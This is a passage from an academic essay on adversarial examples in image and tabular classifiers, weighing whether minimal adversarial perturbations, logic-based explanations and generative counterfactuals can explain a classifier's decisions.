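| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Most of the weakest successful attacks exploited faults that the copies did not share, but almost none of the strongest did. Sharpness-aware training removed many of these faults but left the shared patterns as easy to manipulate as before. Manipulating those patterns took an average change of 0.013 per value with or without sharpness-aware training, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network.

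Crawford and colleagues also repeated the relabelling experiment and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. With perturbations made by Nakkiran's method, the figures fell to 11.3% and 7.8%. After a random flip, crop, slight rotation or colour change, 85.7% of the pictures with those perturbations went back to their true label, while ordinary attacks of the same strength kept the target label 95.1% of the time.

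The score measures agreement between networks with the same design and training, so a fault common to that design would count as a pattern in the data. Superposition could have this effect if the networks arranged their internal features alike. A low score doesn't prove a bug either, because a tiny perturbation may alter a real pattern just enough to change the decision of a network already close to its boundary, without changing the outputs of the four copies much.

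### What people can read in adversarial images

A pattern can predict the class without being visible, so whether people can interpret these patterns is a separate question. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked participants to guess a network's answer. In the first of eight experiments, people saw abstract images that a network had classified as objects such as bagels and pinwheels, and chose between the network's label and a random one. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. People also agreed with the network more often than chance on television-like static, altered digits, and photographs with a patch of noise in one corner.

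Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that Zhou and Firestone reported most of these results as the share of participants who did better than chance. With 48 labels to choose from, a participant needed to match the network's label in only two of 48 trials to beat chance. About 90% of participants met that standard, but on average participants chose the network's label for only 10% of the images, compared with 2% by chance. For the altered digits, the average was 16%, compared with 11% by chance.

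Dujmović and colleagues also varied the labels people could choose from. When the alternatives were objects that looked similar, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, a bright orange curve that a network called a volcano appeared with the choices "lighter", "missile", "table lamp" and "volcano". With random alternatives, agreement was 49.8%. People could tell which labels suited the colours and shapes, but they seldom chose the network's particular label.

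Most of these images were not small perturbations of photographs, and Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested perturbations closer in size to the panda's. They showed people two versions of the same photograph, of an omelette for example, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and asked them, with no time limit, which looked more like a cat.

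When perturbations changed no pixel value by more than 2 of the 255 brightness steps, people chose the version that the perturbation favoured on 52% of trials. A network that was not used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3%. With nearly 400 participants, the human effect was statistically reliable but small (Cohen's $d$ of 0.18, the average deviation from chance divided by the standard deviation across people). The human effect grew with the size of the perturbation.

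A general loss of image quality cannot easily explain this result, because people's choices between the same two pictures depended on whether the question was about cats or trucks. The question is odd when asked about an omelette, though, and participants may have understood it differently. Two related experiments used a more natural question or a better-matched comparison, but people might have responded to sharpness or distortion in those. Veerabadran and colleagues also made every perturbation against several networks at once, which favours patterns that networks share, so their results provide little evidence about attacks on a single network.

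*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) found a much larger effect using adversarially trained networks. It reports that perturbations from these networks with an L2 length of 30 led people to give a different category about 90% of the time, whereas those from ordinary networks had very little effect. For an ImageNet picture, 30 is about eleven times the length of the panda perturbation. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) argues that perturbations from ordinary attacks also contain features that people can identify. That would fit the blue-tinted grass that Shamir and colleagues found when an attack turned a plane into a ship. However, recognising something in an isolated part of a perturbation is much easier than noticing it in the altered photograph.

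### Signal and quirk in a typical perturbation

Three groups have trained networks on relabelled pictures and found that standard perturbations contain information about the target class. The networks' accuracies do not measure how much of each perturbation is informative, because a new network learns from thousands of perturbations. For example, a perturbation of length 0.5 might have only 1% of its squared length along a pattern that predicts the target class, with the rest varying randomly from picture to picture. The informative part would then have a length of 0.05. CIFAR-10 supplies about 5,000 perturbations towards each class. In their average, the informative part would keep its length of 0.05 while the random part would shrink to about 0.007, so the pattern would be easy to detect across the training set even if it were hard to detect in any single picture.

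If only a small part of each perturbation were informative, these experiments would also be consistent with the evidence that perturbations lie mostly off the data manifold. A network could learn nothing about ordinary pictures from a perturbation entirely off the manifold, but Shamir and colleagues found that a small part usually lay along their estimated manifold. The informative part may be larger than the part they found, since their autoencoder discards fine detail that may contain many non-robust features.

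Nobody has measured the proportion of signal in a single perturbation. Crawford and colleagues measured how many perturbations affect other networks. On CIFAR-10, nearly all do at 8/255, but about two-thirds of the successful ones at 1/255 have little effect. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments on digits, perturbations made for one network also fooled another far more often when enlarged. A search for the nearest input with a different label stops at the smallest change it can find, so its results are more likely to be quirks of one network than are the stronger perturbations used in most of the relabelling experiments.

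## Whether an adversarial perturbation explains the decision

The network would have answered "gibbon" if the pixels of the panda picture had been slightly different. The case against treating this fact as an explanation of the answer "panda" draws on several critics. Wachter and colleagues distrusted impossible images, Freiesleben points to regions that training never covered, and Browne and Swift require terms that people understand. None of them makes the whole argument, but together their points give the following:

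1. The perturbed input gets a different output from the classifier.
2. In ordinary use, the classifier would practically never receive that input.
3. The classifier's output there is extrapolation, because the training data did not settle it.
4. An explanation should tell its recipient how the classifier treats the inputs it does receive, in terms the recipient can use.
5. So the perturbation does not explain the decision.

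### Whether the output flips

Premise 1 can fail, because the search for a changed output doesn't always find one. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, tried Wachter's method on 3,755 predictions from 21 tables of data. They ran it once on tree ensembles, which add up the scores of many small decision trees, and once on small neural networks. Checking every result against the classifier confirmed a changed output for 92% of the tree predictions and 89% of the network predictions. Anyone who can run the classifier can make the same check and discard the failures, so this premise is easy to secure.

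### Inputs outside ordinary use

An attacker can print an adversarial picture and hold it up to a camera, so how often a classifier receives such inputs depends on the setting. Freiesleben raises a different objection to premise 2. He thinks many of the misclassified inputs near a photograph are realistic pictures that training did not cover, and that the meaningless inputs are further away. Measurements of distance from the manifold count against this for the smallest perturbations, most of which move the picture off the manifold. But a picture can be slightly off the manifold and still look realistic.

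Izza and Marques-Silva, in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), distinguish three assumptions about which inputs matter: all combinations of feature values, only those that satisfy stated constraints (such as a minimum age for pensioners), or only those that the data distribution would produce. Premise 2 needs the third assumption, but Izza and Marques-Silva work with the first. They point out that a classifier's inputs can drift from its training data, and that training data cover a negligible part of the input space, so any estimate of the distribution may be wrong. Improbable inputs can also occur.

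These are good reasons to consider every input when the aim is to guarantee safety. They are weaker when someone asks about a past decision, because later drift cannot change the input the classifier received. Premise 2 is therefore acceptable as a claim about how often such inputs occur, but whether that frequency matters depends on the purpose of the explanation.

### Extrapolation

Freiesleben supports premise 3 by noting that image classifiers must assign every input to one of a few classes, even inputs that are far from their training images. He concludes that their classifications of those inputs are not trustworthy.

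An explanation can be good even if it relies on an output that the training data did not determine. Izza and Marques-Silva's simplest classifier has one feature and five training examples: 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0, and 0.7 and 1 in class 1. It learned a boundary at about 0.6946, so lowering the example at 0.7 by 0.0054 changes its class. Any boundary between 0.4 and 0.7 would have fit the data, but "anything below 0.6946 would have been class 0" still completely explains the output for 0.7.

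The conclusion also does not follow from the premises, because an untrustworthy output is likely to be wrong about the world, whereas the explanation is about the classifier. A linear classifier, for example, uses the same weights for every input, so its behaviour on an input it never receives in practice can reveal how it scored one it did receive.

The critics can reply using the invented lender with the tilted boundary. Suppose all its applicants have been in their jobs for exactly two years. The lender's score puts a large weight on years in the job, but that weight creates no difference between any two applicants. A perturbation that exploits the weight reveals a real feature of the classifier, but that feature never separates an accepted applicant from a refused one. This suggests a narrower and better version of premise 3, in which the output changes because of something that makes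 no difference among the inputs the classifier receives.

### Terms the recipient can use

One of premise 4's two demands, the demand for usable terms, comes from research on how people explain things to each other. Browne and Swift cite Miller for the findings that explanations are selective, giving only a few causes, and social, suited to what the listener can understand. The panda perturbation changes up to 150,528 numbers by amounts nobody can see, so it is neither selective nor social. Browne and Swift compare such explanations to justifying a driving instruction by listing pixel values. Freiesleben also cites a summary by the psychologist Ruth Byrne, who found that people's own counterfactuals tend to change things that are controllable, recent and not highly improbable.

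The objection is that people differ in which explanations they can use. An engineer can amplify perturbations, average thousands of them or test them on other networks, and so can use an explanation whose terms mean nothing to a loan applicant.

The other demand, that an explanation concern inputs the classifier does receive, is too strict as stated. Lewis's sentence about kangaroos without tails describes animals that nobody meets, but it helps explain how real kangaroos stay upright, because they use their tails to balance. Similarly, an adversarial perturbation can explain a decision if what it alters also influenced the classifier's decision on the original input. Whether it did depends on why the perturbation succeeds.

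### What each cause implies

If a classifier is linear, the perturbation follows the weights, which helped produce the original score. It therefore passes the test, but it reveals little about the particular decision. Consider two applicants refused by the original lender, one with £30,000 and two years in the job, the other with £10,000 and six years. Both score −3 on $2x_1 + x_2 - 11$. The smallest change in L2 distance is the same for both, £12,000 more income and 0.6 more years. In L-infinity distance, it is £10,000 and one year for both. Neither answer reflects that one applicant has a low income and the other a short time in the job. Only the length of the perturbation depends on the applicant, and it shows how far the score fell short.

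A deep network's gradient varies from picture to picture, so the panda perturbation is more specific to its picture than the linear account implies. But the more closely a network fits that account, the less its perturbations explain any single decision.

If the boundary is tilted in a direction in which the data never vary, the perturbation fails the test. With the tilted lender, years in the job add 20 points to every applicant's score, so they cannot explain why one was refused and another accepted. The perturbation shows what would happen if people with other lengths of service started to apply. But when overfitting causes the tilt, the classifier has used the tilted directions to fit individual training examples, so a perturbation partly shows what the classifier memorised.

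If features interfere with one another inside the network, many weakly activated features can together make it misclassify a perturbed panda picture as "gibbon". A natural panda picture activates only a few features, so interference need not have contributed to the answer "panda". In that case, the perturbation mainly shows that the network has stored more features than it can represent without interference.

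Interference also complicates Browne and Swift's proposal to state counterfactuals using internal features. "Had the hubcap neuron been more active, the label would have been 'car'" can be true even when the extra activity is caused by something other than a hubcap. Browne and Swift also report evidence that combinations of neurons can be as meaningful as single neurons, so the number of candidate terms is practically endless.

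The case for treating perturbations as explanations is strongest when they change non-robust features. In the invented example of cats and dogs, an average cat scores 1 from its ears and 4 from a faint texture. An attack that reverses the texture shows where four-fifths of the original score came from. The altered picture may be unnatural, but the texture was present in the original and helped the classifier recognise the cat. The perturbation therefore meets the requirement that an explanation be about the inputs a classifier receives, though a person still cannot see the texture.

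We can't tell from a single perturbation which of these causes is responsible. Testing it on separately trained copies of the network helps, but the smallest perturbations often don't change the copies' decisions, which weakens the claim that the *minimal* change is the one that explains the decision.

### Explanation by minimal adversarial perturbation

Chapman-Rounds, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *EMAP*, propose using the smallest adversarial perturbation to explain a classification, for two reasons. First, they argue that this perturbation points straight at the nearest decision boundary, so the features it changes most "must also be features that have contributed substantially" to the classification. Second, people often ask for explanations of outputs they suspect are wrong, and the perturbation usefully shows them what would have changed the output.

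The first reason is mistaken because how much a feature contributed to the score is different from how much the score would respond to changing it. An applicant with £40,000 and no time in the job also scores −3 with the original lender. Years in the job contributed nothing to that score, yet the smallest L2 change still raises them by 0.6. The same applies to a black pixel with a value of zero. The perturbation measures the score's sensitivity to each feature, which is worth knowing but does not show where the score came from.

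The method itself is designed for classifiers whose gradient is unavailable. In the later version, Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues, in *FIMAP* (2021), first train a neural network $s$, the surrogate, to imitate the classifier. They then train a second network $g$ to produce a perturbation for any input $x$ by lowering

$$\ell\big(s(x + g(x)),\ \text{opposite class}\big) + \lambda\,\lVert g(x) \rVert_2$$

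where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the method favours short perturbations. Once trained, $g$ explains a new input in a single pass, with no search.

They compared the results with those of LIME, a popular method that fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs near an input and reports that model's weights. The classifier was a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, trained to separate points in two interleaved crescents. With the sign reversed, the perturbations for 2,000 points had an average cosine similarity of 0.936 with LIME's weights. LIME took 214 seconds, while the new method took 53.5 seconds to train and then 0.013 seconds to produce all 2,000 explanations. The shortest perturbations also showed which points were closest to the boundary, where the forest's predictions deserve the most scrutiny.

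The agreement shows that a minimal perturbation can serve the same purpose as an accepted explanation method. But these data have only two dimensions, and noise spreads the crescents across the plane, so a perturbation has little room to leave the region of natural inputs. The comparison therefore does not test the situation the critics have in mind.

In the experiment with handwritten digits, a random forest distinguished 8s from 3s. The two perturbations shown in the paper erased part of the left-hand strokes of an 8 and partly filled the gaps in a 3. These changes consist of pixel values, but people can understand them. A search for minimal adversarial perturbations can thus produce an understandable result, at least for two similar digits.

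The third experiment used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The table shows two of the altered records. All other features stayed the same.

| | Age | Years of education | Weekly hours | Race | Sex | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A, original | 36 | 9 | 40 | Black | Male | $50,000 or less |
| Person A, altered | 40.5 | 9 | 42.7 | White | Male | more than $50,000 |
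| Person B, original | 32 | 9 | 40 | White | Female | $50,000 or less |
| Person B, altered | 39.8 | 5 | 42.0 | White | Male | more than $50,000 |

Chapman-Rounds and colleagues conclude that changing person A's race was enough to flip the prediction. The record does not show this, because the altered person is also four and a half years older and works longer hours. To test the conclusion, one would have to change only race and run the forest again. In person B's record, predicted income rises even though the person loses four years of education. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues tentatively attribute this to correlations in the forest's decision boundary.

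Relying on a surrogate is a more general weakness. The surrogate in this experiment was only 88.2% accurate, so a perturbation that changes its prediction may not change the forest's. Freiesleben considers surrogates more acceptable for attacks than for explanations. An attacker only needs the altered input to work, but an explanation based on a poor surrogate describes the wrong classifier.

### The logical duality

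A stronger argument for linking adversarial examples with explanations comes from logic. *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) proves that each can be computed from the other, given suitable definitions. The paper defines an explanation of a prediction as a set of conditions that guarantees the prediction for every possible input that meets them, where dropping any condition would lose the guarantee. A counterexample is a set of the same kind that guarantees a different prediction.

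Their illustration is a textbook problem about whether a restaurant customer should wait to be seated. A set of learned rules yields two explanations for the answer "wait" and three counterexamples. A table lists the explanations in rows and the counterexamples in columns, and each cell names a condition on which the two conflict.

| | Weekday, and not "some" customers inside | Estimated wait over 60 minutes | Not "some" customers inside, and top price |
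|---|---|---|---|
| "Some" customers inside, and wait not over 60 minutes | customers | wait | customers |
| Weekend, not top price, and wait not over 60 minutes | day | wait | price |

The theorem guarantees that no cell is empty. If an explanation and a counterexample did not conflict, some input could meet the conditions of both, and the classifier would have to assign it two different classes. The complete list of counterexamples also determines the complete list of explanations, because the explanations are the minimal consistent sets that conflict with every counterexample.

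An adversarial example is obtained by taking the counterexample nearest to a particular input and leaving the input's other features unchanged. On a weekday with some customers inside, top prices and an estimated wait of up to ten minutes, the rules output "wait". Changing only the estimate to over an hour reverses the output. Ignatiev and colleagues call this an adversarial example because it is the nearest input with a different output, and they do not require the classifier to be wrong about it. Their theorem therefore applies to counterfactuals in general.

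For a single input, a sufficient reason is a minimal set of features whose values fix the output, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values someone could change to alter the output. Izza and Marques-Silva note that, apart from minimality, contrastive explanations are the sets of features in which changes can produce an adversarial example. Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds that a feature appears in some sufficient reason exactly when it appears in some contrastive explanation. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) finds that sufficient reasons are harder to compute, so it is easier to start by searching for changes that alter the output.

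Software that finds adversarial examples can therefore compute explanations. Izza and Marques-Silva start with every feature free to change, within a chosen distance of the original input. They then go through the features one at a time, fixing each at its original value and checking whether an adversarial example still exists. If one does, the feature stays fixed. Otherwise, they free it again. The features that are still free at the end form a contrastive explanation.

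This refutes the conclusion that perturbations never explain a decision, if "explain" has the logicians' meaning. But that meaning allows every combination of feature values, so it doesn't take premise 2 into account. Suppose that changing one pixel turns "ship" into "car". Every sufficient reason for "ship" must then include that pixel, even though nobody describing a ship would mention it. If a perturbation needs changes to every pixel, the duality implies only that a sufficient reason must include at least one pixel.

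The results for images are also hard to use. Izza and Marques-Silva's contrastive explanations averaged 360 pixels for handwritten digits, about 46% of the image, and 218 pixels for road signs, about 21%. They call these sets succinct, which overstates it. In the 2019 experiment, Ignatiev and colleagues got very short explanations by training networks on only two digits, reducing every pixel to black or white and letting only a small patch vary. For an image of a 5 with a 20-pixel patch, any one black pixel in the patch guaranteed "5", so the network answered "6" only when all 20 were white.

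Another weakness is that finding one input that flips the output guarantees nothing about its neighbours. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if $x_3$ is 1 or if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, and otherwise outputs 0. The input (1, 0, 0) gets 0. Changing $x_3$ to 1 makes the output 1 whatever the other two values are, while changing $x_2$ to 1 does so only if $x_1$ stays at 1. In their 2026 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues address this weakness by reporting such conditions with each flip.

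On average, 58.3% of the features could take any value without undoing a tree ensemble's new prediction, compared with 17.4% for neural networks. For 21.8% of the network predictions, the guarantee covered only the flipped input. Choosing a flipped input further past the boundary reduced this to 11.8%. Minimal flips are thus more often isolated for neural networks than for tree ensembles, which gives the critics some support. All these classifiers used tables with at most 60 features, so the figures do not measure how isolated flips are for photographs.

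In the same experiments, counterfactuals often included changes that were unnecessary for the new prediction. With Wachter's method, at least one changed feature was unnecessary in 99.2% of the confirmed cases for tree ensembles and 82.6% for networks. The method changed about 20 features on average, while the logical approach needed about two.

### Faithful and plausible

A counterfactual is plausible if it looks like a real member of the class assigned to it. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the classifier does. Any input that flips the output supports a true statement about the classifier, so an adversarial perturbation is faithful in this basic sense.

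Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, think that this sets the bar too low, because very different inputs can all flip the same output. They give both terms stricter definitions for a counterfactual $x'$ with target class $y^+$:

$$\text{plausible: } x' \sim p(x \mid y^+) \qquad\qquad \text{faithful: } x' \sim p_\theta(x \mid y^+)$$

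Here $p(x \mid y^+)$ is the true distribution of inputs in the target class, and $p_\theta(x \mid y^+)$ is the distribution that the classifier, with weights $\theta$, has learned for that class. Sampling from the learned distribution means starting with a random input and repeatedly moving it towards a higher score for the class, adding a little noise at each step. A counterfactual counts as less faithful the further it is, on average, from these samples. Its implausibility is its average distance from real members of the class.

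An experiment with a simple network that classifies more than 90% of handwritten digits correctly illustrates the problem. Three methods each altered the same image of a 9 so that the network classified it as a 7 with high confidence. Wachter's method produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original. A second method, which searches for inputs that the network classifies with high confidence, produced something like an adversarial example. The third searched through a generative model of digits and produced a much more convincing 7. That image is the most plausible, but the generative model had learned what a 7 looks like, and the classifier may not have.

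The stricter definition of faithfulness does not simply favour adversarial perturbations. A minimal perturbation stops just past the boundary, while the definition's samples come from regions where the target class has a high score. The definition also treats an ordinary classifier as if it had learned to generate inputs. Salvatore and colleagues found that images produced by starting from noise and following a network's scores can still look like noise. If so, the definition's distribution mostly describes how the network responds to inputs it never receives, and premise 2 applies to the definition as well as to the perturbation.

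The conflict appears in the invented example of cats and dogs, where the classifier gives ear shape a weight of 1 and texture a weight of 200. Suppose a generative model gradually turns the average cat into the average dog. The classifier's answer flips halfway, where the values for ear shape and texture are both zero. By then the score has fallen by 5 points, 1 from the change in ears and 4 from the change in texture. But a person can see only the ears change, and so concludes that the classifier looks at ears.

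The smallest L-infinity perturbation changes each value by about 0.025. This leaves the ears almost unchanged but reverses the texture, so the texture accounts for more than 99% of the change in the score. The result may not look like a dog, but it reveals the classifier's reliance on texture, a weakness that the plausible picture hides. Both counterfactuals are true of the classifier, but the plausible one misleads because people can see only the less important part of the change.

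Papers disagree about which property should come first. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) makes plausibility part of fidelity, requiring that the change be plausible in practice and that the classifier respond strongly to it. That definition rules out the panda perturbation. Altmeyer and colleagues want counterfactuals to be only as plausible as the classifier permits, and *Counterfactual Training* holds that plausibility should come from the classifier rather than the explanation method. On their view, an absurd counterfactual is a reason to improve the classifier. This seems right whenever someone can still change the classifier, since a search that always returns plausible images would make a bad classifier look good.

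### A person seeking a different outcome

According to Freiesleben's summary, Wachter and colleagues want counterfactual explanations to guide future action, give grounds for contesting a decision and help people understand it. Different people have these purposes, and the argument against adversarial perturbations is stronger for some purposes than for others.

Someone who wants a loan needs changes she can make. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) therefore requires a counterfactual to be actionable as well as plausible. It counts an input as plausible if its values fall within the range observed in the data and it is not an outlier. The range check alone would not exclude the altered panda, since all its pixel values are within that range.

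*P²CE* distinguishes feasible changes, which a particular person can achieve, from plausible ones, which lead to a probable input. An income of £45,000 is plausible but may not be feasible for someone on £30,000. With the tilted lender, the applicant could instead wait three and a half months and earn £600 more. This is feasible even if no earlier applicant had that length of service. Premise 2 is no obstacle, because she can make the input occur herself.

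The advice would still be risky. If the lender retrained its classifier and got the original score instead, it would refuse her again, although the two classifiers agree on every past applicant. Even realistic advice can fail in this way. Freiesleben distinguishes explaining the model from explaining the process in which people use it, and gives the example of an applicant who needs years to raise her salary and is then turned down because of her age.

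The argument against perturbations holds when the person receiving the explanation cannot make the changes it describes. For example, a traveller whose passport photograph fails an automatic check cannot use a list of invisible pixel changes to take a better one.

### A person contesting a decision

Someone contesting a decision has to show that it had a bad basis, but she doesn't have to find a record she could attain. If changing only her race would have changed the output, the decision depended on race, even if the altered record is rare or the classifier will never receive it. Premises 2 and 3 therefore have little force here, and the argument fails for tables with meaningful features.

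A single counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the lender disregarded race, but logical methods can provide stronger evidence. If an exhaustive search shows that race appears in no contrastive explanation, then by the duality it appears in no sufficient reason either, and the decision for this applicant did not depend on race as an input. The classifier could still use a stand-in for race, such as a postcode. For large networks, such a search may also take too long.

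Invisible pixel changes are much weaker grounds for a complaint. Searches also find perturbations that flip the labels of correctly classified images, so the existence of a perturbation does not suggest that a particular answer was wrong. An unusually small perturbation is better evidence, because it shows that the input was close to the decision boundary. But Izza and Marques-Silva prove that every classifier with continuous features has inputs arbitrarily close to its boundary, unless it gives all inputs the same answer. Closeness to the boundary may justify asking a human to review the decision, but it doesn't show that the decision was wrong.

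### A developer looking for faults

Freiesleben imagines a postal service that reads handwritten digits automatically and pays the sender €5 for every item it sends to the wrong address. Dots around a zero can make the service's network read it as a five, so a dishonest sender could print them and collect the money. The developer needs to know this before anyone does so, when the network may never have received such an envelope. Premise 4 is wrong when the explanation is for this developer, who can work with pixel values and wants to know how the network treats inputs it has not yet received.

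Each cause of adversarial examples also suggests a different repair. Stronger regularisation or more varied data may correct a tilted boundary, and more capacity in the network may reduce interference. If the model relies on non-robust features, its developers can use adversarial training or accept that reliance. A plausible counterfactual could hide all of these faults, as it did with the cat's texture.

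A perturbation shows the developer that the network can fail in a certain way, but not why the network gave its original answer for a particular envelope. To learn that, the developer has to find out whether the dots exploit something the network also uses to read ordinary zeros. This requires many perturbations, other networks to test them on, and some counterfactuals that look like real digits.

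## What changes when the perturbation is made natural

Researchers can make counterfactuals look like real members of a class by restricting the search to realistic inputs, leaving the classifier unchanged, or by retraining the classifier until the nearest input with a different label looks realistic. Both methods test the critics' diagnosis that adversarial perturbations fail as explanations only because they are unnatural. If that is right, a natural perturbation should show people what the decision depended on.

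### Searching through a generative model

If all the invented lender's applicants have been in their jobs for two years, a generative model trained on their records would produce many different incomes but always two years in the job. A search limited to that model's outputs would therefore return £45,000 and two years.

For photographs, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, place a diffusion model between the picture and the classifier as a filter. The filter, $F_\tau$, adds a little random noise to the picture and then removes it in $\tau$ small steps. The noise drowns out faint pixel patterns, and the diffusion model fills in the kind of detail that real photographs have. An ordinary attack then looks for

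$$\arg\min_{x'} \; L\big(F_\tau(x'),\, y'\big) + \lambda\, d(x', x)$$

where $L$ is high when the classifier gives the target class $y'$ a low probability, and $\lambda$ sets how much distance counts. The attack follows the gradient back through the denoising steps as well as through the classifier. A pattern that denoising would erase hardly changes $L$, so the gradient favours changes that survive the filter, and these are mostly large enough to see. The attack takes 50 gradient steps with no limit on the size of the change. For faces, the filter uses 5 of the diffusion model's 50 denoising steps.

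The filter also alters features unrelated to the target, such as the hairstyle when the target is a smile. To correct this, a second stage marks the regions where the altered picture differs most from the original, denoises the altered picture again, and restores the original outside those regions.

Jeanneret and colleagues leave the classifier's weights unchanged because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy, which matters in fields such as medicine. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, their method changed the label for smiling in 99.9% of cases and the label for age in 99.4%. The changes to the images, such as a different mouth or an older face, were visible and made sense. On driving scenes, where the classifier chooses between "forward" and "slow down", the method also changed the label in 99.9% of cases.

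They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features a pretrained network computes for two sets of pictures. A lower FID means the sets are more alike. For smiles it was 1.27, against 3.17 for their earlier method. But most pixels of a counterfactual come straight from the original photograph, which makes the comparison too easy. They therefore also compared the counterfactuals with photographs they had not used to make counterfactuals, and the gap narrowed to 3.97 against 4.89.

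The method did much worse on ImageNet. With L1 distance, it changed only 47% of the labels between zebra and sorrel horse, 77% between cheetah and cougar, and 85% between two breeds of cat. Jeanneret and colleagues point out that an ImageNet classifier relies on many things, including the background. Most of the good results in this literature concern faces or small images, where a single local change is often enough to change the label.

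Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, search among a generative model's codes instead of filtering pixels. If $G$ turns a code $z$ into a picture and $f$ is the classifier's output for the target class, the search repeats

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\, \nabla_z f(G(z))$$

with a small step size $\eta$ until $f$ is high enough. The formula has no distance term. The result stays near the original only because the search begins at the original's own code and stops as soon as it reaches the target. On handwritten digits it turned a 4 into a 9 by curling and extending the left prong, and a 0 into an 8 by squeezing the middle and adding a bar.

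For tabular data, explicit rules can replace the generator. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa, 2026) connects the features in a graph of linear relationships and conditional probabilities. An expert supplies the graph, or a program learns it from the data. A penalty then discourages implausible combinations, such as a pregnant man. Experts can read and correct these rules, which they can hardly do with the weights of a diffusion model.

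### What the generator adds and hides

These methods produce changes that people understand. But Altmeyer and colleagues object that the generator takes over learning what realistic inputs look like, so a convincing picture may reflect the generator more than the classifier it is supposed to explain.

A natural counterfactual could mislead in two ways. It might include changes that the classifier ignores. Suppose that applicants with higher incomes also have larger savings. A generator that has learned this will raise both together, and the applicant may conclude that her savings counted against her even if the lender's score leaves them out. The counterfactual might also omit changes that the classifier would respond to. The lender with the tilted score, $2x_1 + 10x_2 - 29$, would accept the refused applicant at about £30,600 and 2.3 years. A search through the generator gives £45,000 and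 two years for both this lender and the original one, so it doesn't reveal the weight this lender puts on years.

*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that bears on the first error. It uses a newer kind of generator, based on flow matching, which learns to move one picture directly towards another. Each training picture is paired with a similar one that the classifier assigns to the target class. A network learns the direction from the first picture to the second, both at the first picture and at every blend of the two. To make a counterfactual, the method starts from the original and follows the learned directions for 40 small steps. Training combines the flow-matching loss with a second loss, which is low when the classifier gives the target label to the picture as it changes. The paper removes each loss in turn to test what it contributes on CIFAR-10.

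| Training loss | Pictures that reach the target class | FID from real pictures of that class |
|---|---|---|
| Flow matching only | 68.9% | 67.6 |
| Both | 100% | 62.5 |
| Classifier only | 48.9% | 444.9 |

When only the classifier's loss was used, the pictures ended far from anything natural. Flow matching alone still changed more than two-thirds of them to the chosen class, without any gradient from the classifier. The classifier had sorted the training pictures, but its labels are mostly the true ones, since it labels 94.8% of test pictures correctly. The flow had therefore learned mainly what ships and frogs look like.

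In most of the sequences that Sevellec and colleagues show, the label changes early, and the remaining steps make the picture a better example of its new class. Much of the visible change was therefore not needed to change the label. The same effect appears in one of Goldwasser and Hooker's examples, a 6 that their network had classified as a 0. The network's probability for "6" was 0.15 on the original image, 0.27 after encoding and decoding alone, and 0.70 after the search.

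Goldwasser and Hooker also propose scores for what has changed in a counterfactual. They train a separate model $g_a$ to recognise each labelled attribute $a$, such as glasses or lipstick, and compute

$$\phi_a = \frac{g_a(x') - g_a(x)}{\text{range of } a}$$

Averaging the scores over many pictures saves people from inspecting hundreds of counterfactuals. But the scores have the same problem, because they measure how the picture changed. If the generator adds lipstick whenever it makes a face look younger, lipstick will score highly even for a classifier that ignores it.

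The second error, leaving out something the classifier responds to, appears in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026). Its method adds a layer of named concepts, such as "smiling" and "beard", to a diffusion model and lets a user switch each one on or off. The method worked well for smiles. It changed an outside classifier's prediction for 97.9% of faces, compared with 99.8% for a competing method guided by a separate classifier, and it altered the pixels about 31% less.

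The researchers then tried to add beards to pictures of women, a combination that is very rare in CelebA. The rival method pasted on facial hair and changed the classifier's answer in 74.8% of cases. The concept-based method left the faces almost unchanged and changed the answer in 1.3%. Oueslati and colleagues count this as a success because the method preserves the correlations in the data. That is defensible for image editing, but somebody who wanted to know how the classifier treats bearded women would learn nothing from the concept-based method's pictures, and might conclude that a beard makes no difference. Some of the rival's 74.8% may come from visual artefacts instead of the beards, but the difference between the two methods is too large to ignore.

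One way to check counterfactuals without the generator is to test the classifier on real photographs. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed that counterfactuals that changed a face from "young" to "old" often added a frown. When they photographed a person with and without a frown in the same scene, the frown changed the classifier's answer from young to old. Their counterfactuals also suggested that the classifier treated high cheekbones as a sign of smiling. It did label an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks raised its confidence.

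These were real photographs, so the generator did not affect the result. A couple of photographs are too few to show how often a frown matters, but they show that the counterfactuals had identified something the classifier uses. The unsmiling face is also an adversarial example by Freiesleben's definition, because the classifier gets it wrong. It is entirely natural, and a developer can learn more from it than from most perturbations.

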